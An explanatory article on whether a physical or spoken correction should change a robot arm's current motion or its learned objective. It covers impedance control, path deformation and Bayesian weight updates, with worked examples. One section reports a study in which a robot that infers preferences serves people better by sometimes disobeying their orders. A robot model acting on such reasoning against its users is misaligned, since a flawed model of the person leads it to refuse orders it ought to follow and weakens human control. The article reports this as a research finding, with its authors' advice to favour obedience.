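# Whether a human correction should change a robot's current action or its objective

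## What a correction can change

When a robot does a task in a way that people working beside it dislike, they may correct it by pushing its arm, guiding it along another path, or telling it to do something else. Engineers first had to make sure that the robot responds safely to physical contact. They must also decide whether a correction should change only the robot's current motion or also the objective it uses to plan its motions.

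A robot arm might carry a cup of coffee across a kitchen table on a route that passes over an open laptop. If a person pushes the arm sideways until the cup is clear of the keyboard and then lets go, the arm could return to its route, keep to the side for a while, or treat laptops differently from then on. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, noted that robots had traditionally resumed their original behavior after such a push, and argued that the push holds useful information about how the robot should do its task. In one task in their user study, much like this one, an arm moved a cup over a laptop and participants had to push it clear.

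### The objective behind the route

A trajectory is the sequence of positions, planned or executed, that takes the arm from start to goal. Many trajectories would deliver the coffee, so the robot needs some way to rank them. The function that ranks them is the objective. In much of the work on physical corrections it is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measured aspect of behavior, such as the length of the path or the cup's height above the table, and its weight is the number that fixes how much it counts and in which direction. Two features are enough for the coffee and the laptop:

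R(ξ) = θ₁ · L(ξ) + θ₂ · C(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, L(ξ) is its length, and C(ξ) is its closeness to the laptop, summed over every position along it. The weights are θ₁ and θ₂. The robot plans by searching for the trajectory with the highest R, so a negative weight acts as a penalty.

Suppose the direct route has length 1.0 and closeness 0.8, while a detour has length 1.2 and closeness 0.1. The robot starts with a weight of θ₁ = −1 on length and θ₂ = 0 on closeness, so it ignores how close the cup comes to the laptop. The direct route scores −1.0 and the detour −1.2, so the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard. If a correction changes θ₂ to −0.5, the direct route scores −1.4 and the detour −1.25, and the robot takes the detour. The switch happens at a θ₂ of about −0.29, and any more negative weight also leads to the detour. The robot can therefore choose correctly between these two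 routes even with a fairly poor estimate of the weight.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues used the same two features in a simulation, calling them "velocity" (in effect, path length) and "laptop". Their robot initially gave weight only to path length, so it planned a straight line. Their full objective also subtracts a penalty for the person's effort, since people want the coffee to arrive safely without having to steer it there. They assumed that the robot already had the right features and lacked only the right weights. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps the linear form but relaxes that assumption by letting the system add, broaden or drop features in response to a spoken correction.

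### Four places for a push to take effect

The smallest change is to the robot's current motion. When a person pushes the arm, it yields and the cup moves aside, but the plan stays the same. When the person lets go, the arm returns to its planned trajectory, and if the laptop is still ahead, the coffee passes over it. Impedance control has this effect because it makes the arm behave like a spring attached to its planned path. To protect the laptop, the person must keep holding the arm away, or push it again, until the cup is past.

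A push can also change the rest of the current trajectory. *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) describes a method that bends a stretch of the path ahead of the arm according to the force the person applies. The bend covers a fixed interval of time, after which the path rejoins the original. In the coffee example, the arm would stay to the side for a while after the person let go. But its objective would be unchanged, so if the bend ended while the arm was still passing the laptop, the cup would drift back over the keyboard.

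If the push changes the objective for this task, the robot revises θ₂ and plans again, which also changes parts of the route that nobody has touched. If the closeness feature covers laptops in general, the arm also steers around a second one at the far end of the table, because the objective now penalizes closeness there too. Losey and colleagues give a similar example in which a person corrects the arm closer to one table and it also moves closer to the next. They compared learning the objective with path-bending in their coffee-and-laptop simulation, where a simulated person pushed whenever the robot strayed too far from the preferred path. The robot that revised its weight followed that path unaided after four corrections. The one that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person, since each push fixed only a local stretch. This was about the easiest version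 of the problem, because the robot was a point moving in a plane with one unknown weight to learn.

Finally, the new weight can remain part of the objective on later occasions. The robot then carries tomorrow's coffee around the laptop before anyone touches its arm. But Losey and colleagues observe that people's objectives can change "from task-to-task and even day-to-day", and Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should apply a learned objective to new instances of a task.

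Some newer systems explicitly separate lasting preferences from temporary requests. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot assistant with a stored profile for each user. Its planner is instructed to save lasting preferences in the profile and keep temporary requests only in the current conversation. A user who has once mentioned being vegetarian can later say just "Serve me food" and get a carrot. If the user takes back a preference, the planner replaces or deletes the entry.

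### Complying now and learning for later

What the robot does while a person is pushing it and what it retains afterwards are separate decisions. An override changes the robot's current behavior but not its objective. An objective update revises the robot's estimate of the objective, so its later behavior changes too. A robot can do either one, both, or neither.

| | The objective stays the same | The objective changes |
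|---|---|---|
| **The robot complies now** | The arm yields to the push, then returns to its route. Tomorrow it plans a path over the laptop again. | The arm yields, then carries the coffee around the laptop, today and tomorrow. |
| **The robot does not comply now** | The arm resists the push and stays on its route. Tomorrow it does the same. | The arm resists the push, perhaps because a child's hand is on that side. Tomorrow it plans a path around the laptop. |

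In the familiar case, a robot complies with a correction without learning from it. Impedance control works this way, as does shared control, in which the person and robot trade the roles of leader and follower. Shared control lets the user redirect the arm for the moment, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that the robot's long-term behavior stays the same. Some standard controllers neither comply nor learn. They treat any outside force as a disturbance and hold the arm to its predefined trajectory.

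A mild form of learning without complying is common. Bajcsy and colleagues contrast their method with earlier ones that learn an objective from a person's demonstrations or corrections but apply it only the next time the robot performs the task, leaving the current run unchanged. In the stronger form, the robot is able to do what the person asks, but it uses the request to learn about the person's preferences and then does something else.

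Separate parts of a system can also make the two decisions. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that takes spoken corrections. One module decides how to respond, and another extracts what is worth keeping once the skill or plan is complete. In one example, a robot told to put scissors in a drawer reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still shut, and a person tells it to open the drawer first. The robot responds by making a new plan, but it should also remember the more general fact that it has only one arm, which will matter for other tasks. Zha and colleagues note that earlier systems mostly handled corrections temporarily and could lose them as newer exchanges filled the language model's limited context.

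### A command about now, or evidence about what the person wants

These designs reflect two readings of a correction. On one reading, the push is a command to move the arm away from this spot now. The robot has carried it out once the cup is clear, and any further change goes beyond what the person asked for. On the other reading, the push is evidence about what the person wants, so it bears on every situation where the same want applies, including the laptop at the far end of the table and tomorrow's coffee. The two readings usually lead to the same motion while the person's hand is on the arm, but they differ in what the robot should do after the person lets go.

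*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models the two readings formally. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot then chooses what to do. Only the person knows the weights in the objective. A "blindly obedient" robot always carries out the latest order. The alternative robot uses every order so far, including the latest, to estimate the weights, and then takes the action that scores highest under its estimate. Often that is the action the person ordered, but even when it is not, the order has changed the robot's estimate.

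In this model, which robot serves the person better depends on how good the person's orders are. If the person always orders the best action, the best possible robot behaves exactly like the obedient one. If the person sometimes errs, the best inferring robot does better on average than the obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the inferring robot obeyed less and less as its estimate improved, until it followed only the optimal orders.

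These results assume that the robot has an accurate model of the person, which Milli and colleagues did not expect real robots to have. A robot whose model lacks a feature the person cares about can refuse orders it should follow. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that until then designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

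### How far a correction should reach

The scope of a correction is the set of situations in which the person means it to hold, and it can be very small. Suppose a guest in the same kitchen leans on the table with an elbow in the robot arm's path, and the host pushes the arm left to avoid it. The host means the correction to hold only until the elbow moves, perhaps a minute later. If the robot adds a lasting penalty for the right-hand side of the table, it will take a longer route the next morning, even though the kitchen is empty. Applying a correction outside its scope is called over-generalization. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the coffee still arrives and nobody connects the slower route with the earlier correction.

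A push can also apply well beyond the place where it happens. The host might push the arm away from a laptop on the table, meaning to protect every laptop in the house. If the robot learns to avoid only that laptop, it will carry the next cup over another one on the counter, and the host will have to push again. This is under-generalization, the failure to apply a correction everywhere it was meant to apply. It is easier to notice than the needless detour because the person has to repeat the correction.

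The push that clears the elbow and the push that protects the laptops could be identical in force and direction, so the robot cannot tell the correction's scope from the contact alone. Spoken corrections can be ambiguous too. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and the person says "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. Both rules fit the objection, but if someone moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot becomes fine under the laptop rule and is still wrong under the edge rule.

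The right scope may also depend on distinctions that the robot's features do not represent. Someone who tells a robot to keep water away from a laptop may mean all electronic devices, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a language model to widen the feature to include phones and calculators. The intended rule can also be narrower. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested the rule that an arm should avoid the laptop only when it carries an open cup. An earlier learning method, whose inputs did not include whether the cup was open, produced the same penalty for open and closed cups. Two models that represented the scene as a graph of objects and their attributes came close to the correct penalty of zero for closed cups. Ngui and colleagues generated the training examples themselves,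 including closed-cup examples that they marked as "no preference". A person who pushes the arm away from a laptop once, while it holds an open cup, does not give the robot a closed-cup example.

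## Yielding to a push without learning from it

Engineers have built many controllers that let a push override a robot's current action without changing its objective, mostly to keep people safe around moving arms. The most widely used is impedance control, which Hogan proposed in *Impedance Control* (1985).

### The arm as a spring

Hogan was thinking mainly of industrial tools and artificial limbs. A robot that drills or grinds pushes on its surroundings and they push back, so commanding a position is not enough. Hogan's controller takes two commands, a motion to follow and a relation that sets how much force the arm exerts when something moves it off that motion. He called the relation a "disturbance response". The motion is a "virtual trajectory" because the arm always heads towards it but need not reach it.

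A person's push enters this scheme as one more disturbance. In the simplified form that Losey and colleagues ran on their robot, the command to a joint is

u = B · (q̇ᵣ − q̇) + K · (qᵣ − q)

Here u is the motor's torque, q is the joint's actual angle, qᵣ is its planned angle, and a dot marks a velocity. The commanded torque is damping (B) times the velocity error plus stiffness (K) times the position error.

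Suppose K is 50 newton-metres per radian, B is 10 newton-metre-seconds per radian, and the plan holds the joint still. A person pushes with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, at a point half a metre from the joint. This makes a torque of 10 newton-metres, and the joint turns until the stiffness term balances it, at 10/50 = 0.2 radians. The point under the person's hand moves 10 cm. If the joint were twice as stiff, that point would move 5 cm.

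When the person lets go, the stiffness term drives the joint back and the damping term slows it. If the arm's inertia is small enough to ignore, the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−5t), where 5 is K divided by B. The arm is 3.7 cm from its planned position after 0.2 seconds and 0.5 cm away after 0.6 seconds. If the planned position has moved in the meantime, the arm returns to the new position.

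### Stopping, going limp and running late

In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) tested several other reactions on a lightweight arm built to work alongside people. The reactions differ in what happens after the contact ends.

| Reaction | During the contact | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | The arm keeps to its path and its timing. | The old plan continues. |
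| Stop | The arm holds the position where it detected the contact. | The arm stays there until something restarts the task. |
| Go passive | The motors cancel only the arm's weight, so a person can move it freely. | The arm has no path to follow until the controller switches back. |
| Move with the force | The arm travels away from the contact. | The arm comes to rest off its path. |
| Re-time the path | The arm slows down, stops or backs up along its own path. | The old plan continues, late. |

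A plan gives a position for each moment, and re-timing changes how fast the controller moves through those moments. Normally, the controller advances the plan's clock by the same small amount at every step. Haddadin and colleagues multiplied that amount by a factor that depends on how hard the person pushes against the direction of travel. The factor is 1 when nobody pushes, falls to 0 at a chosen force, and becomes negative beyond that, which moves the arm backwards along its path. A purely sideways push has no effect, so a person could delay the coffee's arrival over the laptop but could not steer the coffee around the laptop.

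The three reactions that leave the arm off its path need a rule for resuming the task. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues (2024) had their robot wait for a signal, such as a timeout or a touch, then return to where the collision happened and continue the task. They reasoned that the way back was probably clear because the arm had just travelled it. In the kitchen, this rule would bring the cup back to where the person first pushed it and then send it over the keyboard. Vorndamme and colleagues also note that industry has adopted little beyond plain stopping.

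These designs have worked well on the problem they address. When Haddadin and colleagues' arm struck a person's chest at 0.7 metres per second, stopping and going passive both kept the force below about 75 newtons, half the limit proposed in the industrial safety standard of the time. An arm that stops can trap a hand against the table, while a passive one lets the person pull free, so the best reaction depends on the situation. But all of these reactions are designed on the assumption that the plan was right and the contact was the problem.

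### Bending the next stretch of the path

Trajectory deformation goes a step further and changes the plan itself, though only for a stretch. In the notation of Losey and colleagues, the rule is

ξₕ = ξᵣ + μ A⁻¹ U

The planned trajectory is ξᵣ, and the result, ξₕ, is the intended trajectory, the robot's estimate of the whole path the person would have preferred. U lists the force at each point of the path, which is zero except where the person is pushing. μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend.

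A five-point path shows what A does. The first point is the start and the last is the goal, and neither may move. Call the sideways displacements of the three points between them d₂, d₃ and d₄. A common choice of A penalizes differences between neighboring displacements:

d₂² + (d₃ − d₂)² + (d₄ − d₃)² + d₄²

The first and last terms compare a point with an endpoint, whose displacement is zero. Expanding the squares gives a matrix A with rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). The rule then solves A · d = μU to find the displacements d that follow the push at the lowest penalty.

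Suppose the person pushes on the third point with 20 newtons, and μ is 0.5 cm per newton, so that μU is (0, 10, 0). The equations are

2d₂ − d₃ = 0

−d₂ + 2d₃ − d₄ = 10

−d₃ + 2d₄ = 0

In the first and third equations, each neighbor moves half as far as the middle point, so the second equation gives d₃ = 10. The five points, in order from start to goal, move by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 cm. If the person pushes on the second point instead, the points move by 0, 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0 cm.

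The −1 entries in A tie each point to the ones before and after it, so the neighbors move too. If A had 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, only the third point would move, jumping 10 cm to the side and leaving a spike in the path that no arm could follow smoothly. The endpoints stay fixed because they are not among the unknowns, so the coffee still arrives where it should. If the penalty left out the two terms that include the endpoints, the three middle points could slide sideways together without increasing the penalty.

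The original version by Losey and O'Malley bends only the stretch of path just ahead of the arm. Its matrix penalizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because people's reaching movements keep jerk low. Losey and O'Malley also assumed that the person would keep pushing with the same force for the whole stretch. They fixed the first two and last two points, which fixes both position and speed at each end, so the person feels no jolt where the bend joins the old path.

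Ten people tried this method on a motorized wrist exoskeleton, which moved a cursor around a circle on a screen. Two obstacles lay on the circle, and the robot's planned path ran through them. Participants pushed for 58 percent of each lap with impedance control alone and 21 percent with deformation added, which also cut the torque they applied by about half. With deformation, the cursor touched the obstacles slightly more often and strayed further from the circle between obstacles. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second was close (p = 0.073), and ten participants could easily be too few to detect a small loss of accuracy.

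### Telling a bump from a push

An arm that bends its path in response to force will also bend it when someone bumps into it by accident. Losey and O'Malley therefore smoothed the force signal and ignored forces below a minimum. Haddadin and colleagues added an upper threshold, because accidental collisions typically produce high peaks of force. Their arm re-timed its path in response to moderate pushes and switched to another reaction, such as going passive, when the force passed the threshold. Force alone is a rough guide to intent, though, since a person can lean on an arm by accident or shove it hard on purpose.

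*The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction*, a 2024 survey, describes another system that combines a force sensor at the robot's hand with measurements of motor current. The task can also help a robot interpret contact. In an example from *Workspace monitoring and planning for safe mobile manipulation* (2020), a robot handing an object to a person should expect a pull on the object and let go.

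Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, trained two neural networks. The first detects that a person is touching the arm, and the second uses the strength of the force over time to classify the contact as intentional or accidental. The second network correctly classified about 90 percent of time samples from the person who had supplied its training data and about 82 percent from four new people. For the new people, it mistook more than a quarter of the accidental samples for intentional ones. Some of these errors occur in the first moments of a contact, before the network has enough data. In a live test, the system recognized a deliberate push in under a second.

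The robot then moved away from accidental contacts and yielded to intentional ones. In one test, a person deliberately pushed its hand while it was wiping a table, and the hand followed. When the push ended, the robot resumed its task as planned. Lippi and colleagues had found a way to recognize a deliberate push, but they used it only to choose how the robot should yield.

Even if a robot could perfectly distinguish deliberate pushes from accidental ones, that would not be enough to determine whether it should learn from a push. A host who moves the robot's arm away from a guest's elbow does so on purpose, but may want to change only that movement.

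### The case for leaving the objective alone

The elbow example is also the simplest argument for overrides. An impedance controller yields to the host's push without inferring the reason for it, so there is no inference to get wrong. Trajectory deformation requires a guess about the path the person would have liked, but a bad guess lasts only as long as the deformation.

An override also does less harm when a robot mistakes a bump for a deliberate push, because the robot only makes a brief detour. A robot that updates its objective could carry the mistake into every later trip. Such mistakes would probably be common, given the error rates that Lippi and colleagues found with new people.

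Overrides are also easy to predict. In the spring example, 20 newtons move the hand 10 cm today and will do the same next month, whatever happens in between. This predictability matters when certifying a robot as safe. Vorndamme and colleagues write that current safety standards rule out machine learning for choosing a robot's collision reactions, because it offers no guarantees. Their point is about collision reactions, so it does not rule out a robot that yields in a fixed way and revises its objective separately.

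An arm also has to yield before it can work out what a push meant, because the force of a collision can peak before the arm has time to replan. In collisions with a test rig, Haddadin and colleagues measured a first peak of force that was over in less than 25 milliseconds, whereas Losey and O'Malley (2019) reported in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions* that replanning a complex motion took a second or more. But the arm can still work out what the push meant afterwards. The learning robot of Losey and colleagues follows its plan using impedance control, and differs from an ordinary one only in that the plan can change.

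Losey and O'Malley also found that when a robot's description of its possible trajectories was badly wrong, learning from corrections eventually worked less well than merely yielding to them.

### Pushing again on the next trip

Treating a push as a temporary override works when the problem will soon pass, such as a guest's elbow in the robot arm's way. But if the person pushed because of a mistake in the robot's objective, the arm will return to the same wrong route and the person will have to push again.

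With the spring described above, someone who wants the cup 10 cm to the side must press with 20 newtons for as long as the arm is passing the laptop, on every trip. A softer spring would take less force, but the arm would follow its plan less accurately when nobody was touching it.

Bending the path reduces the effort per trip but not the number of trips that need a push. Participants in the exoskeleton study completed 65 laps with each controller, including practice, and the two obstacles were there every time. A lap took just over six seconds and each bend lasted 1.25 seconds, so the planned path returned to its original circle well before the participant reached the same obstacle again. Participants therefore still had to push the cursor around both obstacles on the last lap.

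Replanning would not help either, because the robot's plan is already the best one under its objective. However often the person has pushed the arm aside, that objective still doesn't account for the laptop, so the robot carries the next cup of coffee over the keyboard.

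## Treating a push as evidence about the objective

To keep the next cup away from the keyboard, the robot has to revise the objective that produced the route. Its only evidence is a force at its joints, so it needs a way to infer the objective's weights from that force. Bajcsy and colleagues developed a method in 2017, and Losey and colleagues gave the full version in 2021.

In a plain-language account of their work, Bajcsy and colleagues argue that people often push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, and that its objective therefore can't be quite right. Their method depends on this claim.

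### An objective the robot cannot observe

In this method, the reward at each moment is

r = θ · φ(x, uᵣ, uₕ) − λ‖uₕ‖²

Here x is the robot's state (the positions and speeds of its joints), uᵣ is the torque from its motors, and uₕ is the torque the person adds. φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights, so θ · φ is the weighted sum of the features at a single moment. The last term is the penalty for the person's effort, and λ sets its size.

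If the robot knew θ, it could work out the best action in every state, and nobody would need to push it. But only the person knows θ. The researchers therefore treat θ as a part of the world's state that the robot cannot observe, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each value that θ might have, and revises it using the person's pushes as observations.

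A push is an unusual observation because it also moves the arm and requires effort from the person. A robot that solved the whole problem would predict the person's future pushes and account for them when choosing its actions.

### How a push changes the odds

To revise its belief, the robot needs to know how likely a given push would be under each possible objective. The method uses this model:

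P(uₕ | x, uᵣ; θ) ∝ e^Q(x, uᵣ + uₕ; θ)

Q is the total reward that follows if the person and robot apply these torques now and the robot behaves optimally from then on. The person is "noisily rational", meaning better pushes are more likely but poor ones still happen.

Suppose the robot starts with a 10 percent probability that the laptop matters to the person, and the person can push the arm aside or leave it alone. If the laptop matters, Q is 2 units higher for pushing than for leaving the arm alone. If it doesn't, pushing is wasted effort and Q is 1.5 units lower. The model gives the push a probability of 88 percent if the laptop matters and 18 percent if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, one push raises the probability that the laptop matters from 10 to 35 percent. A second raises it to 72 percent and a third to 93 percent.

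A robot that treats pushes as random disturbances would consider a push equally likely whether or not the laptop matters, so its belief that the laptop matters would stay at 10 percent however often the person pushed. In the model, doing nothing is also evidence. If the person watches the cup approach the laptop and leaves the arm alone, the probability that the laptop matters falls below 2 percent.

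### Three simplifications

No robot arm could do this calculation in full while someone is pushing it. A seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven speeds, all continuous, and the calculation must also include the unknown weights. Recent solvers could not exactly solve even a toy problem with four state variables within a second, as Losey and colleagues point out. Losey and colleagues simplified the calculation in three ways.

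The robot plans as if it would learn the true θ at the next time step, an approximation called QMDP that separates estimation from control. It updates its belief about θ from the pushes it receives and plans with its current belief. The robot never relies on the person to move the cup, which is an advantage, but it also never tries a movement just to find out whether the person objects.

They then replaced the belief with a single estimate, the most probable value of θ given the starting weights and the pushes so far. The estimate takes much less memory to store and much less computation to plan with, but the robot no longer keeps track of how sure it is.

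Finally, they replaced policies, which specify an action for every state the arm could be in, with trajectories, which are single paths. The robot searches for the path ξ with the highest θ̂ · Φ(ξ), where θ̂ is its estimate of the weights and Φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the path. It then follows that path using impedance control.

Working with trajectories also makes a push easier to interpret. Calculating Q for a raw force would mean solving the rest of the task for each candidate θ. Instead, the robot bends its planned trajectory ξᵣ with the deformation rule described earlier, and takes the result as the intended trajectory ξₕ. The model of the person becomes

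P(ξₕ | ξᵣ; θ) ∝ e^(θ · Φ(ξₕ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²)

so the robot only has to add up features along a path.

Losey and O'Malley's deformation rule also assumes that the timing of the original path is correct, and its bends leave the total duration unchanged. A person therefore cannot teach the arm to move more slowly by pushing it. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about timing would need a different approach.

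### From a bent path to new weights

The "∝" in the last formula stands in for a normalizing constant, which makes the probabilities of all possible intended trajectories add up to 1. The constant depends on θ, and calculating it exactly would mean integrating over every path the person might have wanted. The researchers used Laplace's method, which looks only at paths near the planned one, and arrived at

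P(ξₕ | ξᵣ; θ) ≈ e^(θ · ΔΦ − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²)

where ΔΦ = Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ) is the difference in features between the intended and planned trajectories. The more strongly an objective favors the intended trajectory over the planned one, the better it explains the push.

By itself, this formula would favor ever larger weights, since doubling θ doubles θ · ΔΦ. The method therefore adds a prior, a bell curve centered on the robot's starting weights θ̂⁰ with variance α. Taking logarithms, and dropping the effort term because it does not contain θ, the best estimate after one push is the θ that maximizes

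θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α

At the maximum the slope is zero, so ΔΦ − (θ − θ̂⁰)/α = 0, and θ = θ̂⁰ + αΔΦ. The method treats pushes as independent of one another once θ is given, so later pushes simply add their own terms. The rule is

new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended trajectory − features of planned trajectory)

Suppose an arm is carrying a cup and has two weights to learn, one for closeness to the table and one for closeness to the person. Both start at 0, and path length keeps a fixed negative weight. The person presses the arm down towards the table and, in doing so, also pulls it slightly towards themselves. The intended trajectory scores 0.4 higher than the planned one on closeness to the table and 0.15 higher on closeness to the person. With α = 0.5, the update is

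(0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.15) = (0.2, 0.075)

The robot will now accept a somewhat longer path to keep the cup near the table. It will also go slightly out of its way to pass near the person, who may not have wanted that. Updating only one feature per push is one way to limit such mistakes.

The learning rate α sets how much a single push changes the weights. With α = 1, the same push would give weights of (0.4, 0.15). Since α is also the variance of the prior, using a high learning rate means assuming that the starting weights could be far off.

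A push can change the weights without changing the route. In the coffee example, the robot switched to the detour once the weight on closeness to the laptop fell below about −0.29. Suppose a push bends the direct route enough to reduce its closeness by 0.4. With α = 0.5, the weight falls from 0 to −0.2, and the direct route still scores higher. A second, identical push lowers the weight to −0.4, and the robot takes the detour. A real arm can also choose routes between these two. It updates the weights at every time step while the person is pushing, so one long push can have the effect of several short ones.

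When nobody is pushing, the intended and planned trajectories are identical, so ΔΦ is zero and the weights don't change. In the full model, by contrast, leaving the arm alone lowered the probability that the laptop mattered. Under the fast rule, a robot that has learned a mistaken weight keeps it until someone pushes the arm again to correct it.

### Why one push also changes the path near a second obstacle

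Losey and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that must pass two obstacles. It plans a straight line from start to goal, and a person pushes it away from the first obstacle. The robot bends its path, compares the features of the bent and straight paths, and updates its weights. Then it discards the bent path and searches for the best path under the new weights. The new path stays farther from both obstacles, although the person pushed the robot only near the first.

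The new weight applies along the whole path, as with the second laptop on the kitchen table. Suppose passing close to either obstacle adds 0.5 to the path's total closeness, and a detour around it avoids this but makes the path 0.1 longer. Path length has a weight of −1. If closeness has a weight of 0, the robot makes neither detour. If a push near the first obstacle changes that weight to −0.3, each detour avoids a penalty of 0.15 and adds one of 0.1, so the robot makes both.

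If the first obstacle was a vase and the second a wall, the second detour may waste time, but a robot with a single feature for all obstacles cannot learn the difference.

Losey and colleagues had the robot replan the whole path from start to goal, although planning only from the arm's current position would be quicker. If the plan always began wherever the person had just moved the arm, the arm would never be off its path, and the person would feel no resistance. People use that resistance to sense where the planned path is and whether they need to keep correcting it.

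### Earlier versions of the same rule

Other researchers had already arrived at nearly the same update in different ways. In coactive learning, a system proposes an output, a person responds with a better one, and the system shifts its weights towards the improved version. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, had web search and film recommendations in mind. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D, the engine can infer that the order B, D, A, C would have been better. Their "preference perceptron" adds the features of the improved ranking to the weights and subtracts those of the original.

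Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that each correction closes at least some fixed fraction of the gap between what the system offered and the best option, so the user's version need not be the best possible. They prove that the system's average shortfall has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. They also show that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Corrections that fall short of the assumption raise the limit.

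This guarantee is harder to apply to a robot arm because the robot extrapolates the intended trajectory from one push, whereas search users provide the clicks themselves. If the person wouldn't prefer that trajectory, the update counts as a bad correction even if the push was sensible.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied coactive learning to two-armed robots that did household chores and grocery checkout. Users could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list or move a single point on the path, sometimes by taking hold of the arm. The robot had to learn many more weights than in the cup examples. It used 75 features for the motion of the arm and the object, as well as weights for combinations of object properties, such as a liquid passing near something electronic. Losey and colleagues' rule becomes the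 same as the one in this paper if the intended trajectory is the planned trajectory with one point moved. The main difference is that Jain and colleagues' robot, like some other earlier systems, used a correction only in the next round.

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted outdoor robots to learn to choose routes from an expert's complete demonstrations. In one experiment, their method learned to stay on the road when trained on one example route and to travel more covertly when trained on another. The method looks for weights that make the expert's route score higher than every alternative, by a larger margin the more the alternative differs from the expert's. Each step of the online version compares the features of the expert's route with those of its strongest competitor. Removing the margin and replacing the expert's route with the intended trajectory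 gives the same rule again.

The two traditions make different assumptions about the quality of the person's input. Jain and colleagues compared their method, coactive learning, with an online version of maximum margin planning that treated every correction as the best possible trajectory. On a measure of how well each method ranked trajectories, where 1 is perfect, coactive learning scored 0.89 in the grocery tasks and 0.85 in the household tasks, while maximum margin planning scored 0.45 and 0.54. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the contradictory examples that build up when a system treats modest improvements as ideal trajectories.

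The update rule was not new, so the main contribution of Bajcsy and colleagues was to derive it from the problem of how a robot should respond to a push. The derivation makes the assumptions explicit. The update is justified only if the person meant to correct the objective and the bent path is a reasonable guess at what they wanted.

### Impedance control and deformation as special cases

The same derivation covers controllers that let a push override the robot's motion. If the robot never updates its weights, the best trajectory never changes, and the robot performs impedance control around a fixed path. This corresponds to α = 0 in the prior, meaning the robot is completely certain of its starting weights. If the robot adopts the bent path as its new plan without updating its weights, it performs trajectory deformation.

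| | Impedance control | Trajectory deformation | Learning the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use of the push** | The arm yields while the force lasts. | The arm yields, and the force bends the planned path. | The arm yields, and the robot compares the bent path with the planned one. |
| **Weights** | No change | No change | They shift by α times the difference in features. |
| **Plan after the push** | The old path | The bent path | The best path under the new weights |

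### What the approximations cost in simulation

Losey and colleagues used simulations to measure how much the simplifications hurt performance. A point robot carried a cup across a plane, and the simulated person wanted it closer to the table. They compared the fast rule with a fuller solution that tracked the probability of two possible weights, 0 and 1, starting with 10 percent on the correct one. They measured performance by regret, the amount by which the robot's total reward fell short of the best possible.

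When the simulated person chose pushes according to the method's own model, normalized regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the fast rule. When the person instead guided the robot back to the preferred path whenever it strayed too far, the fuller solution needed corrections at one fewer time step than the fast rule. Losey and colleagues considered the difference between the two learning methods negligible compared with the gap between either of them and impedance control.

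The fuller solution in that comparison was itself a QMDP, so it already separated estimation from control, and nobody computed the solution to the original problem. The gap between 0.55 and 0.62 therefore measures only the effect of using one estimate and working with trajectories, not what the robot loses by never testing what the person wants. The researchers also chose α so that the fast rule would match the fuller solution after the first correction, but a robot in a kitchen would have no fuller solution to match.

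In the coffee-and-laptop simulation, where learning took fewer corrections and less effort than deformation, both robots bent their paths with the same formula, so the advantage came from updating the weights and replanning. (One sentence in the paper has learning requiring more effort, but the results chart and the stated conclusion both have it requiring less.)

### Ten people and a seven-joint arm

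Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the method on a real arm with seven joints. The ten participants came from the Berkeley community, and all had technical backgrounds but no experience with that robot. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, but it tilted the cup in one, held it too high above the table in another, and took it over a laptop in the third. Each participant tried each task twice with a learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. The order of the two robots varied between participants.

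The learning robot did better on all three objective measures. Participants applied less force (F = 86.29), spent less time in contact with the arm (F = 75.52), and achieved a lower task cost (F = 21.85), meaning the cup's path was closer to the desired one. An F value measures how clearly a difference between conditions stands out from the variation within them, not how large the difference is. All three differences had p-values below 0.0001.

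These p-values probably make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The tests had 116 error degrees of freedom, which is what an analysis of 120 separate runs would give, but the runs came from only ten people. Task cost was also a narrow measure, covering only the feature that participants had to fix in each task. If someone tilted the cup while lowering it, the tilt would not have counted.

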